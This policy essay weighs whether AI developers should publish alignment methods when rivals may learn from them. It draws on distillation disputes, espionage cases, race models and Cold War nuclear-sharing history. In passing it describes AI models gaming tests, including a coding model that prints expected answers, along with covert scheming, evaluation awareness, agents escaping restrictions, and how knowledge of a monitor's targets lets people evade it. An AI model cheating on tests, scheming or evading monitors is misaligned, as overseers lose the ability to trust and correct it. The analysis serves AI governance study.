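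A model's hidden reasoning could reveal more, since it sometimes shows that the model has noticed a test or is planning to cheat. According to Infobae, Anthropic found that Alibaba had added a fixed instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning, and that Zhipu had collected and cleaned reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 in 770,609 exchanges over ten days. Anyone with that material could search it for remarks about being tested, and might find the evaluation awareness that a developer planned to report in its next paper. It is unknown whether any Chinese company has done this.

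Distillers may learn little about how to make a model safe. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and the Forum warns that they can keep strong coding skills while learning little or none of the safety training, though neither offers measurements. If they are right, a rival that distills gets capable models but few of the methods that keep the originals safe, so it would learn more from an alignment paper than the volume of distillation suggests.

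How much a disclosure adds to what a rival knows can also change from month to month. A paper describing how Claude reasons during tests would have added less in July, when distillers could extract that reasoning in bulk, than after Anthropic's safeguards had made it 10 to 100 times scarcer. A disclosure about a model adds less once the model is released, because rivals can then query it themselves. Anthropic says that when it released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A developer therefore gives away less if it waits until a model's release to describe its behaviour.

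### Knowledge that leaves with people, and theft

Rivals can learn some things about a developer's methods without studying its models or papers. Toner points out that researchers often carry trade secrets about training from one employer or country to another. A developer's know-how may therefore be widely known in its industry before anyone publishes it.

Fairly few researchers may move from American to Chinese companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay there. It attributes this partly to pay, since early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for local prices. But a single engineer who moves can pass on an insight that is short enough to state in a sentence. That engineer's knowledge also stops at the day they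 left, so it covers the methods behind older models better than those behind the newest.

Thieves have also taken secrets from AI companies. Toner described three cases to the Senate:

- In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and extracted information about how the company develops its technology.
- In January 2026 Linwei Ding, who had taken confidential files while working at Google, became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Much of the material concerned Google's AI chips.
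- In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training datasets to leading American developers.

Toner doesn't say that any of this concerned alignment, and doesn't attribute the OpenAI or Mercor breach to China. But the cases make K harder to estimate, because a company can list what it has published and count the suspicious queries it has caught, but may not know what a thief has read. It will overestimate what a paper adds if it assumes that nothing has leaked, and will publish secrets that were still safe if it assumes that everything has.

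Toner uses the same point to argue that AI companies should disclose more. Sensitive information is already at risk of espionage on a company's own computers, she says, so the risk of sharing it should be measured against that baseline, not against perfect secrecy. She lists the kinds of information that governments and the public most need, such as test results, the goals that models are trained to pursue and the reasons developers think their precautions are adequate. These overlap very little with the trade secrets that help a competitor, such as model designs, training recipes and full datasets.

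Papers on alignment methods contain information on both sides of Toner's distinction. The rate at which a model cheats is a test result, and the aim of stopping it is no secret, but the fix is part of a training recipe. A developer could use the distinction to separate the findings that others need from the details of how it trained the model, though a rival's engineers may need those details to make the method work.

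### How well outsiders read open documents

A rival's analysts will not extract everything that could be inferred from a document. How much they extract depends on their skill, and the distillation dispute offers some evidence of this skill because outsiders have been trying to use Chinese developers' publications to work out what those developers did.

Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. Some of the papers were very specific. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model and assembling 10,750 examples in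 two languages, which they used to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

The review succeeded, but its task was fairly easy because the researchers had written down what they did. It showed that distillation was widespread and how some people did it, but not how much it had contributed to any company's best model. A competitor would most like to know that, and the companies had the most reason to leave it out.

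Analysts who go beyond what a document states can reach opposite conclusions. Lambert inferred from the timing that Claude Fable 5, released publicly in June 2026, probably had no influence as a teacher on Moonshot's Kimi K3. The NSA, CISA and FBI later stated that Moonshot had extracted significant amounts of Fable 5 data to train K3. According to Lin, Moonshot had told Chinese media that the model's gains came from architectural changes, not distillation. The agencies may have seen evidence that was not public, and Moonshot has an obvious interest in its answer. Lambert knows the field well and reasoned sensibly, but without more evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether he was wrong.

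Some Chinese models have introduced themselves as Claude. Lambert plausibly attributes this to training on Claude's reasoning at the imitation stage, but a model might also pick up the phrase from ordinary web pages, because Claude's answers are common on the internet. By Bayes' rule, a model calling itself Claude is evidence of distillation only to the extent that models distilled from Claude do this more often than other models.

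These examples can't give a success rate. Calculating one would require a record of every inference that analysts made from open documents, including the ones they abandoned, and a check of which were right. The available evidence is a collection of stories, and people retell correct inferences far more often than wrong or abandoned ones. The goblin guesses are an exception, because people made them in public before OpenAI gave its explanation, but a handful of guesses by volunteers can't show how well a rival's analysts would do.

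### A test of what readers extract

None of these accounts measures what a rival's engineers would learn from an alignment paper, but a developer could measure this directly using its own drafts.

The developer would choose a set of alignment papers it had not yet published. For each paper, it would write factual questions about its systems to which it knows the answers, such as whether the failure occurred in a released model, whether the reward signal used customer ratings, and whether the team tried the fix on a larger model and found that it failed. Some questions should be about things that never happened, so that readers who suspect everything score badly.

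Teams of outside engineers would play the rival. Each team would have the published literature, paid access to the developer's models and a fixed number of days to assign a probability to every answer. Half the teams, chosen at random, would then receive the draft papers. The other half would get the same extra time without them, because people also improve their guesses by thinking longer. All the teams would revise their probabilities at the end of that time.

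A team's gain on a question is

log₂(probability it gave the true answer afterwards / probability it gave the true answer before).

If a team raises its probability that a failure occurred from 70% to 92%, it gains 0.4 bits if the failure did occur. If it didn't, the team's probability for the truth falls from 30% to 8%, and it loses 1.9 bits. The average gain of the teams with the papers, minus that of the teams without them, estimates how many bits the papers added per question. For readers who reason perfectly, this difference equals the conditional mutual information on average, but for real readers it will usually be lower.

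The test would have to be fairly large. If gains varied as much as in the invented example at the start of this section, where the average is 0.12 bits, a developer would need about 165 independent questions to estimate one group's average with a standard error of 0.04 bits. Questions about the same paper are not independent, so a real test would need more.

The same teams could also show how much time a paper saves. The developer would ask some of them to reproduce the fix on an open-weight model, either with or without the draft, and compare how long they took. Research agents like the ones Anthropic set to work on ten alignment failures could easily repeat this comparison many times, since they don't remember previous attempts.

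A test with hired teams would probably understate what a determined state could learn. They would have only a few days and no access to stolen files or former employees of the developer, while a state could combine a paper with material collected over years. The developer could imitate a leak by giving some teams extra private information and see how much more they learn from the same paper. It would also have to trust the teams with unpublished drafts and the organisers with the true answers, so the safest papers to test are those it already intends to publish.

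## What a rival could do with the information

A rival could use what it learns from a developer's paper to attack a weakness in the developer's products, avoid repeating the developer's mistake, copy part of the developer's training, choose a better target for its spies, or change the pace of its own work. These uses require different facts, remain possible for different lengths of time, and don't all harm the developer.

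### Five uses and their costs

To attack a model in use, a rival needs to know of a fault, roughly what triggers it, and that the developer hasn't repaired it. Jailbreaks still work, which shows that models on sale have such faults. The knowledge is useful until the developer repairs or withdraws the model, which can happen quickly. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering update after three days. If people have downloaded a model's parameters, the fault may last for years, because the developer can't recall their copies. Publishing a repair can help the developer, because other developers can then fix the same fault, and a rival that had already found it and was saving it for a conflict can no longer use it. Some military secrets can lose their value in the same way. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives the example of alleged American techniques for disabling North Korean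 missiles, which would stop working if North Korea understood the flaws and fixed them.

A rival needs to know what caused a failure to avoid repeating it, but does not need the details of the fix. OpenAI's warning that user ratings can outweigh other reward signals gives competitors enough information to check their own training. Such a warning is useful until a rival would have found the problem itself. The developer that shares it gives up a small commercial advantage, but benefits if the failure could cause damage across borders. The United States was in a similar position when it shared permissive action links with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides saw the benefit, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the nuclear weapons.

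A rival that wants to copy useful training methods needs specifics, such as the graders, the data or the weight given to each reward signal. Settings tuned to one model go out of date with that model, while a good grader or data set may be useful for several generations of models. A developer that discloses these specifics loses part of its lead, whether or not the rival cares about safety.

A paper that names an internal tool, a team or a data supplier can show a thief where to look for valuable material, and the name may stay useful for years. The potential loss is large. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites an estimate that spying brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two. But a developer that knows what it has revealed can guard it more closely. According to Green and Long, French intelligence obtained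 documents in the 1980s that revealed most of the KGB's efforts to collect Western technology, and the United States allegedly used them to feed the Soviets false information, including about stealth aircraft.

A rival that wants to adjust its pace needs to estimate how capable the developer's best model is and when the developer built it. The estimate is out of date by the next major release, usually within months. A rival that thinks it is behind may hurry and neglect safety, which endangers the developer too, or it may give up the race. It may also waste money. CSBA, an American defence think tank, suggests that the United States could selectively reveal classified capabilities so that its rivals spend resources on countermeasures. Researchers have used two formal models to study whether knowing a rival's capabilities makes a race more dangerous.

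### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning complete safety. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

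A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus its enmity towards that team. At an enmity of 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much capability counts compared with dropping precautions. When µ is small, even a weak team can win by dropping its precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own safety level alone. They did this under three conditions, and in each the safety level can't exceed 1:

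- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses a safety level of µ / (enmity × n).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses capability / (enmity × (n − 1) + 1).
- If everyone knows everything, the leader chooses its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity.

For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
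|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is always safest, because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead has little reason to take risks. Which of the last two columns is safer depends on µ and enmity. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only when it is weak, so a reckless winner emerges only if every team is weak. When everyone knows everything, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, however strong they both are. As µ grows and capability matters more, close contests become less common, but not as quickly as contests between two weak teams. Public knowledge is therefore worse than private knowledge when µ is high, though it can be better when both µ and enmity are low.

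### Adding luck to the race

Emery-Xu and colleagues kept the payoffs and the three conditions but limited the race to two states and changed two assumptions. In the earlier model the higher score always wins. In theirs, a state wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead)),

where "lead" is its score minus the other state's, e is the base of natural logarithms, and m is the decisiveness of the race. Suppose two states are equally capable and one sets its safety level 0.2 lower than the other. It wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 88% of the time if m is 10. When m is low, cutting corners buys so little that neither state wants to risk a disaster for it.

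Public knowledge is then usually safer than private knowledge. A weak state learns that it can't catch up and stops taking risks, while two closely matched states still have little to gain from recklessness. The order reverses only in highly decisive races. With an enmity of 0.9 and µ at 1.44, this happens at an m of 6, where the corner-cutting state in the example would win about 77% of the time. As m grows without limit, the higher score becomes certain to win, which is what Armstrong and colleagues assumed. The two models therefore differ mostly in how large a role luck plays in research.

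The other change lets the loser's precautions affect the risk too, for instance because the loser runs dangerous tests before the race ends. This makes a disaster more likely under all three conditions, because each state now gets only part of the benefit of its own caution and is therefore less cautious.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the results with history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own long-range missiles. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 of them and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public information might have prevented that race. But the launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, spurred competition by accurately showing that the Soviets were slightly ahead in a close contest, and the Americans launched their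 own satellite four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its rivals into a race. Because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, the cases show that the mechanisms are plausible but not how often each one operates.

Some evidence also comes from the AI industry. In a summary for a general audience, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager pointed out that leading laboratories regularly published results about their capabilities and still invested in safety, contrary to the prediction of Armstrong and colleagues' model. The laboratories may have had other reasons to invest, such as their customers or the law.

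### What the models say about an alignment paper

Neither model describes a leak from an alignment paper very well. Both treat capability as either fully hidden or fully visible, while a paper gives readers a rough and dated impression of it. Armstrong and colleagues mention "uncertain and fuzzy" information as a possible refinement but leave it out. A paper also informs only the rival that reads it, and the developer learns nothing about the rival in return. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure and spying to future work.

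The closest starting point is the case in which each side knows only its own capability, and a paper brings the rival slightly closer to knowing both. The assumptions of Emery-Xu and colleagues suit AI better, because research involves luck and a developer that is behind can still release a dangerous system. If their assumptions are right, a small, accurate leak is more likely to ease a race than to intensify it, as long as neither side thinks a slight lead would decide the outcome.

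A disclosure that does no harm early in a race could be dangerous near its end. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists on all sides were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast when they would have a bomb, and they spent far more and took greater risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a rise in decisiveness and suggest that states believe a race is decisive when they expect fast, predictable progress.

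A paper based on small or old models may also lead a rival to underestimate the developer. A dramatic account of one escape may lead the rival to overestimate it, as Khrushchev's boast did for the Soviet Union. If the rival can copy enough to catch up, it may also become willing to use a risky technology that it had avoided. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of such races, a state that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader, provided that the competitors are only moderately hostile or the state that is behind isn't very capable.

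Both race models also leave out the purpose of sharing an alignment method. In each of them, a given amount of safety always reduces performance by the same amount, whereas a good method would make that reduction smaller. This is easy to add to Armstrong and colleagues' model, because halving the performance that every team gives up for safety has the same effect as doubling µ. Suppose there are two teams with an enmity of 1, µ is 1, and each team knows only its own capability. The chance of disaster is then 67%. If both teams adopt a method that halves the lost performance, and the disclosure also reveals both teams' capabilities, the chance falls to 42%.

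A minor improvement might not make up for the leak. If the same teams start at a µ of 2, where the risk is 33%, a method that makes safety only 10% less burdensome and reveals everything raises the risk to 38%. The method would have to make safety about 24% less burdensome to keep the risk at 33%. These figures exaggerate both the harm, since no paper reveals everything, and the benefit, since the developer already has the method and only the rival's safety becomes less burdensome.

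### Why transparency can endanger a state

Governments that share alignment methods might also want to check that the other side uses them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why agreements that need this kind of checking often fail. In their model, one state could build weapons secretly and another wants to make sure it doesn't. Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating, but it may also reveal things that would help the monitoring state win a war. For example, inspectors who confirm that a base has no banned weapons also learn how to attack it. An agreement is possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough monitoring to deter cheating. If monitoring revealed nothing else of military value, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat.

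Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's best-known example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what they revealed to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which they could count through ordinary spying, but not armies or air forces, which they could have checked only through inspections.

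Coe and Vaynman say the problem is worse when other secrets are "colocated" with what inspectors need to check. Alignment training would be a hard case. To confirm that a rival trains its models with a certain safeguard, inspectors would probably need to see its graders, data and training records, which also show how it makes its models capable. The inspectors might also find faults that would help them attack the models.

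A developer can publish an alignment method without submitting to inspections, but the paper provides little of the reassurance that inspections are meant to give. Readers can test whether the method works, but not whether the developer uses it on its best models. The developer therefore takes on some of the risk of transparency without proving that it has kept any promise it made.

### When states reveal what they can do

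*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2019) offers a rule for military secrets. A state should conceal a capability that is unique and that an adversary could easily counter. It can reveal one that isn't unique if the adversary would be slow to respond. In 1983 the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to expose a Soviet lie about the shooting down of a Korean airliner. Other countries could intercept such messages too, and the Soviets would have found it hard to change their procedures. The United States kept quiet about its ability to track Soviet missile submarines. When a spy ring gave the secret away, the United States needed years to recover part of that ability. The paper extends the argument to long peacetime rivalries, in which a state may give up some military advantage for political gain.

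By this rule, developers can disclose training methods more freely than detection methods. A training fix that stops a model from cheating on its tests still works as well after a rival has read about it. But if people know what a misuse monitor looks for, they can try to avoid it.

A developer that wants its rival's models to be safer has to explain how its alignment method works, because the rival can't use the method if it knows only the results. A state that wants to deter a rival can reveal less about its weapons. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets know that stealth aircraft were effective but misled them about how stealth worked. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, likewise advises states to show what a weapon can do and withhold the technical data.

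### The case for publishing

The essay *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, posted on LessWrong, argues that states should publish the code, training procedures and tests for their alignment methods. It claims that publishing them gives up no strategic advantage, because alignment methods only help a developer avoid losing control of its AI. But it also concedes that RLHF improves both safety and capability, so the claim is too strong and the case for publishing is better without it.

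A developer would be among the victims if a rival's system ran out of control, so it benefits from that system's safety whether or not it trusts the rival. The information it reveals by publishing an alignment method loses value as it repairs faults and releases new models, while the rival can use the method in every model it trains from then on. Publication also requires no treaty or inspectors, so it avoids the obstacle that Coe and Vaynman describe.

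Openness may also reduce hostility. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing discoveries as a way to build trust. In their model, a fall in enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 42% to 23% when µ is 2 and everyone knows everything. Outsiders will also test the developer's method, which may improve it. Holmes makes a similar point about weapons, which tend to perform badly if nobody has practised with them under realistic conditions.

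### The case for withholding

Publication reveals something about the developer whatever the rival does afterwards, and the developer cannot take it back. The benefits come only if the rival reads the paper, finds that the method works on its own models, accepts any loss of performance and keeps using the method when it is in a hurry. A rival in a hurry may well take only the parts that improve its product.

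A developer that publishes also gives up something it could have traded. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the leader shares technical discoveries and the state that is behind agrees in return not to pursue one kind of technology. A rival that can already read the discoveries has less reason to agree. A government that shares information may also lose its sources. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) warns that companies may stop telling government safety institutes about their systems if the institutes pass the information on too widely, and the institutes may not know enough to ask for what is missing.

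### Where the two cases disagree

The dispute can be put as a sum. Let q be the increase in the probability that the rival uses the method because of the publication, B the benefit to the developer if it does, and C the cost of the leak and of the rival's gain in capability. Publishing is worthwhile if

q × B > C.

If B is 100 and C is 5, q must exceed 5%. People who favour openness tend to think B is enormous, since it includes avoiding a catastrophe, while those who favour secrecy think q is close to zero. None of these works measures how often developers adopt a rival's published safety methods.

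The harm from publishing an alignment method is less certain than advocates of withholding it suggest. A rival gains little capability if it adopts nothing from the paper or could soon have worked out the method anyway. But then the paper also does little to make the rival safer, so a developer can't claim both that the paper is harmless because the rival already knows everything in it and that it will make the rival much safer. The only harm that doesn't depend on the rival using the method comes from what the paper reveals about the developer.

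Rivals are also most likely to adopt the methods that improve their products, as RLHF did, so q and C tend to rise together. The main exceptions are methods for preventing an accident that the rival also fears. The Soviet Union had its own reasons to stop anyone from setting off its weapons without permission, and a developer whose agents have escaped their restrictions has similar reasons to adopt a method that would have stopped them.

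## Ways to remove sensitive detail from a method

A developer that wants to share an alignment method can change its description to reveal as little as possible about the developer's own systems while leaving the recipient enough to make the method work, a practice known as sanitization. Some details are easy to cut, such as the codename of an unreleased model, which may interest a rival's analysts but doesn't help its engineers use the method. But a grader's criteria both show how the developer trains its models and help the recipient build its own grader, so removing them protects the developer but makes the method less useful.

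The inequality q × B > C can help a developer decide what to cut. Here q is the added chance that the rival uses the method, B is the benefit if it does, and C is the harm from what the rival learns beyond what it already knew. A cut lowers C, but it often lowers q as well. Suppose B is 100 (all the numbers here are invented).

| Version of the account | q | C | q × B − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10% | 5 | 5 |
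| Without the model's name | 9% | 3 | 6 |
| Without the model's name or the training details | 4% | 1 | 3 |

This developer should cut the name and keep the training details.

### Changing the model or the numbers

The coding model that prints the expected answers instead of computing them may be the developer's flagship. If so, the developer can reproduce the cheating and the repair in an open-weight model and publish only that experiment. Readers then don't see how often the flagship cheated or what else it can do. The recipient can also download the same open model and check the results. That model may even be the recipient's own, as when Anthropic's automated researchers worked on Alibaba's Qwen.

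The choice of failure still reveals something about a developer's systems, because researchers tend to study failures that worry them, and describing a very specific trick suggests that they have seen it. A developer can make this choice less revealing by addressing several failures at once, including well-known ones like the ten that Anthropic gave its agents. But a list of well-known failures leaves out those that appear only in the newest models, which may be the ones other developers most need to hear about.

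The recipient also gets weaker evidence. A small model may not misbehave until researchers induce a fault, and a repair for an induced fault may not work on one that arose on its own. The methods Anthropic's agents found still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, but flagship commercial models are probably much larger than that.

If the developer has to report results from its own model, it can give them in relative terms. OpenAI could have reported only that its anti-scheming training made covert actions in o3 about 30 times rarer, withholding the rates both before and after training so that readers couldn't calculate one from the other. Even then, a rival that can buy access to o3 can estimate the original rate with its own tests and divide by 30 to estimate the rate after training.

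Without a failure rate, the recipient doesn't know how many tests to run. If a model misbehaves 13% of the time, 100 runs will produce about 13 failures before the repair, enough to make a large drop obvious. If it misbehaves 0.13% of the time, the recipient needs 10,000 runs to see about as many. A rough range, such as "between 5% and 20%", would be enough to plan the experiment.

### Cutting names, dates and scale

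A developer that removes a model's name and dates may leave other clues to them. OpenAI gave no start date for its long-running internal model, but a footnote about a public contest showed that the model was in use before 14 May. A reference list can also date a study, because researchers can't cite a paper before it exists.

Recipients lose more when a disclosure omits the scale of an experiment. Engineers need to know roughly how large the model was, how much data the researchers used and how long training took, because a method that works at one size may fail at another. Here too, a range is often enough.

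The best-known attempt to publish a sensitive project without its technical details is the Smyth Report, the US government's account of how it built the atomic bomb. The Army released about 1,000 copies within days of the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, and Princeton University Press published an edition in September. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, withheld the details but let the physicist Henry Smyth describe which ways of producing bomb material had worked and roughly how, because he expected newspapers to find that out anyway. Critics argued that he should have withheld the list of working methods instead, since a country that knew which methods led to a bomb would discover the details as it went along.

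This objection applies to some alignment methods. An addition to the training objective roughly quadrupled the result of Anthropic's agents on sycophancy, and it can be described in one sentence. A developer that published only that sentence would still give away much of the method's value.

Smyth included material in his draft that he expected to be removed before publication. In letters quoted in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012), he told Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, that he had included criticism of the choice of site to record that people held such opinions. The criticism was removed, as he had expected. A developer could also write a complete internal account and then cut it down. It would know exactly what it had withheld, but the complete account would be a target for theft.

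One of the cuts to the Smyth Report came too late. The Army's edition explained that some fission products can hinder the chain reaction in a reactor, an effect called poisoning. It also said that unforeseen poisoning had very nearly prevented the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, from operating. Groves had considered the Hanford incident a borderline secret. The Princeton edition kept the general explanation but dropped the sentence about Hanford. The Soviet translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition, but their version included the missing sentence word for word. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who reviewed the translation in 1948, concluded that a Soviet specialist had gone through the report in great detail and that the trouble at Hanford was no longer secret.

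The evidence doesn't establish that the deletion drew Soviet attention to the sentence. The translators certainly had a text that contained it, but they may have compared the editions and noticed the gap, or they may simply have worked from two texts. A reader who later compared several copies reported that the British edition of 1945 had also kept the sentence. The deletion could not protect a fact that was already in print, and anyone who compared the editions would have learned which fact the Americans regretted publishing.

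The missing sentence is much like what an AI developer might want to cut from a paper. The general explanation of poisoning described one way reactors can fail, while the sentence about Hanford revealed that America's own reactors had nearly failed that way. A developer that wants to withhold such a detail has to remove it before the first version appears, because readers can compare versions of a paper as easily as Willison compares versions of Claude's system prompts.

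According to the physicist Frank von Hippel, countries that wanted nuclear weapons found the report useful for teaching but had to fill in the details themselves. The Soviet bomb doesn't show whether the rest of Groves's cuts worked, because the Soviet Union got the design of the Nagasaki bomb from two spies, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall. Likewise, removing details from a paper gives little protection against a rival that has stolen the original.

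### Waiting, or sharing only what suits older systems

A developer can delay publishing the full account until newer models have replaced the one it describes. The delay makes information about capability and schedule less valuable, but it does little to protect things that stay useful, such as a good grader or the name of a data supplier. During the delay, the recipient trains models without the method.

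How long the developer should wait depends on how large the leak is. Suppose again that q × B is 10 if the developer publishes now, and that this benefit falls steadily to zero over two years, by which time the rival would have found the method on its own. Suppose also that the harm from the leak halves every six months.

| Cost of the leak now | Publish now | Wait six months | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
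| 9 | 1 | 3 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 8 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

Waiting six months triples the net benefit for the more harmful leak, but no delay is worthwhile for the less harmful one. Waiting is also a poor choice for a failure that could do damage at any moment, such as agents breaking out of their restrictions.

Instead of waiting, a developer could share only methods that suit older models. The United States tried something similar in the 1970s, when it secretly helped France, an ally, with its nuclear forces. *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* (Burr, 2011), a collection of declassified documents, shows that in 1971 President Richard Nixon agreed to help France make its existing missiles more reliable but not develop new ones.

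The limit soon came under pressure. By 1972 French officials were asking for help with the next generation of missiles, and in early 1973 Nixon approved several more sensitive kinds of assistance, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*. In June 1975 President Ford added information on missiles with multiple warheads. These political decisions were made partly to improve relations with France, and a government would probably concede less to a rival. But a recipient that has had help with its old systems will naturally ask for help with new ones, and methods for shaping a model's behaviour don't divide neatly by generation.

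### Sharing a test or a principle

A developer can let a recipient check for a failure without revealing how to fix it. For the coding model, the developer could share programming tasks that are easy to cheat on and a way to count instances of cheating. The recipient would not see the training data, the reward signals or the fix. It would still learn what kind of cheating the developer looks for, and if the tasks came from real training, it would also learn what the developer trains on.

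The recipient has to find its own fix, which may take little work if the test is good and agents like Anthropic's can search for it. But when those agents optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection, the result barely carried over to other benchmarks. If a developer shares only one test, a rival's models may therefore pass it but misbehave elsewhere. The developer would do better to share several tests and keep others back so that it can check the rival's models later.

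Rivals can also share the software for running tests and each write their own questions. Bucknall and colleagues think that general testing frameworks such as Inspect, from the UK's AI Safety Institute, and Singapore's Project Moonshot probably don't expose sensitive information about national infrastructure. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has used both in a joint exercise. The recipient gets much less help this way, because it still has to work out what to look for.

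Another option is to explain the principle of a repair but withhold its design. Bucknall and colleagues cite cryptographic standards as a precedent, since countries agreed on common security frameworks but kept their own implementations private. The closest historical parallel is the permissive action link, a safety device for nuclear weapons whose basic design the United States shared with the Soviet Union. Archival records of later talks with France show how American officials tried to discuss such a device separately from the weapon it protects.

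In November 1971 the US secretary of state, William Rogers, sent the embassy in Paris a letter for the French from John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research. According to the archive's summary of the cable (Rogers, 1971, *Cable from William P. Rogers to American Embassy Paris*), Foster set out which safety procedures and systems the two sides could discuss. He excluded two legal categories of secret: Restricted Data, which covered weapons design, and Formerly Restricted Data. The second exclusion was awkward because that category included information about safety and storage. According to the Wilson Center account, the Americans could describe the principles of permissive action links but not their details. Another document suggests that they left themselves a loophole for sharing some details.

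The rule seems to have limited what France got from the talks. In early 1974 General Wickham, an aide to the US defense secretary, noted that French political leaders did not consider the work on safety and warhead handling particularly valuable, according to the State Department's *France, 1973–1976*. The missing details may not have been the reason, since French leaders most wanted help with missiles and warheads. The Americans also gained from the talks, which they had agreed to partly because they expected to learn more about the French arsenal.

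A principle is enough when the recipient can do the engineering itself. A competent weapons laboratory can design a lock that only authorised people can open once it knows that a weapon needs one. Similarly, a competent AI developer can apply the principle "score the model's programs on tests it has never seen" without further detail. "Combine several reward signals without letting one dominate" is much less helpful, because choosing the weights is the hard part.

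### Answering only whether the recipient is on the right track

A developer could also comment on the recipient's method instead of describing its own. The recipient would explain how it plans to stop its model from cheating, and the developer would say only whether the plan looked right or wrong.

The United States discussed giving France this kind of help, known as negative guidance, because American law restricted the transfer of information about weapons design. Burr compares it to twenty questions. In the summer of 1973 the French defence minister, Robert Galley, asked for negative guidance on the trigger of a French warhead. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told him the Americans could "critique what you are doing" and say "That's the wrong way." Kissinger believed this didn't require the consent of Congress.

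A yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit of information, but twenty answers can distinguish between 2²⁰ possibilities, or just over a million. Suppose a recipient has listed 16 possible repairs, exactly one of which works. If it can ask about groups, starting with "Is it one of these eight?", it needs four answers. If it has to ask about one repair at a time, it needs about eight on average. A developer can therefore slow the leak by commenting only on complete proposals and limiting their number.

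Negative guidance may still be very valuable to the recipient. After Galley met the US defense secretary that September, Kissinger's deputy, Brent Scowcroft, reported in *Memorandum From the President’s Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)* that such guidance was apparently France's most urgent need and would save it the most time and money. He also reported that the Defense Department was reluctant to proceed without a formal decision by the president, so the department evidently thought even a yes or no could do harm.

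The answers also reveal something about the adviser, since "that's the wrong way" suggests that the adviser has tried that way. Kissinger said he didn't want France to "duplicate our mistakes". If a developer gave this kind of advice about an alignment method, the plans it rejected would gradually give the recipient a list of the developer's failed experiments.

The recipient gives up more, because it has to show its work first. Foster thought the best way to help was to look at French designs and suggest changes, according to the archive's summary in the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation, 'Visit of French Defense Minister Galley; Strategic Programs'* (1973). France accepted this from an ally, but a Chinese developer would hardly welcome it from an American competitor, or an American developer from a Chinese one. The recipient would also have to trust the answers. It can check a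 "yes" by trying the plan, but a false "no" could turn it away from a good method it then never tests. The adviser can also use the answers as leverage. Kissinger wanted to make Galley "drool" for information and to control how much he got.

Historians know more about the request for negative guidance than about its use. The released documents don't show when France received any on its warheads. By the end of 1974 an American official called the subject essentially dormant, and in August 1975 the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, was still asking for negative guidance on submarines and multiple warheads, according to State Department records. That year Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a State Department official, told the French that the law was an obstacle, contrary to what Kissinger had suggested in 1973. The evidence that the Americans gave such guidance comes mostly from the political scientist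 Richard Ullman, who interviewed more than 100 former officials for a 1989 article. Tertrais, in *New Revelations in US-French Nuclear Cooperation*, adds that Giscard mentioned the technique in his 1991 memoirs.

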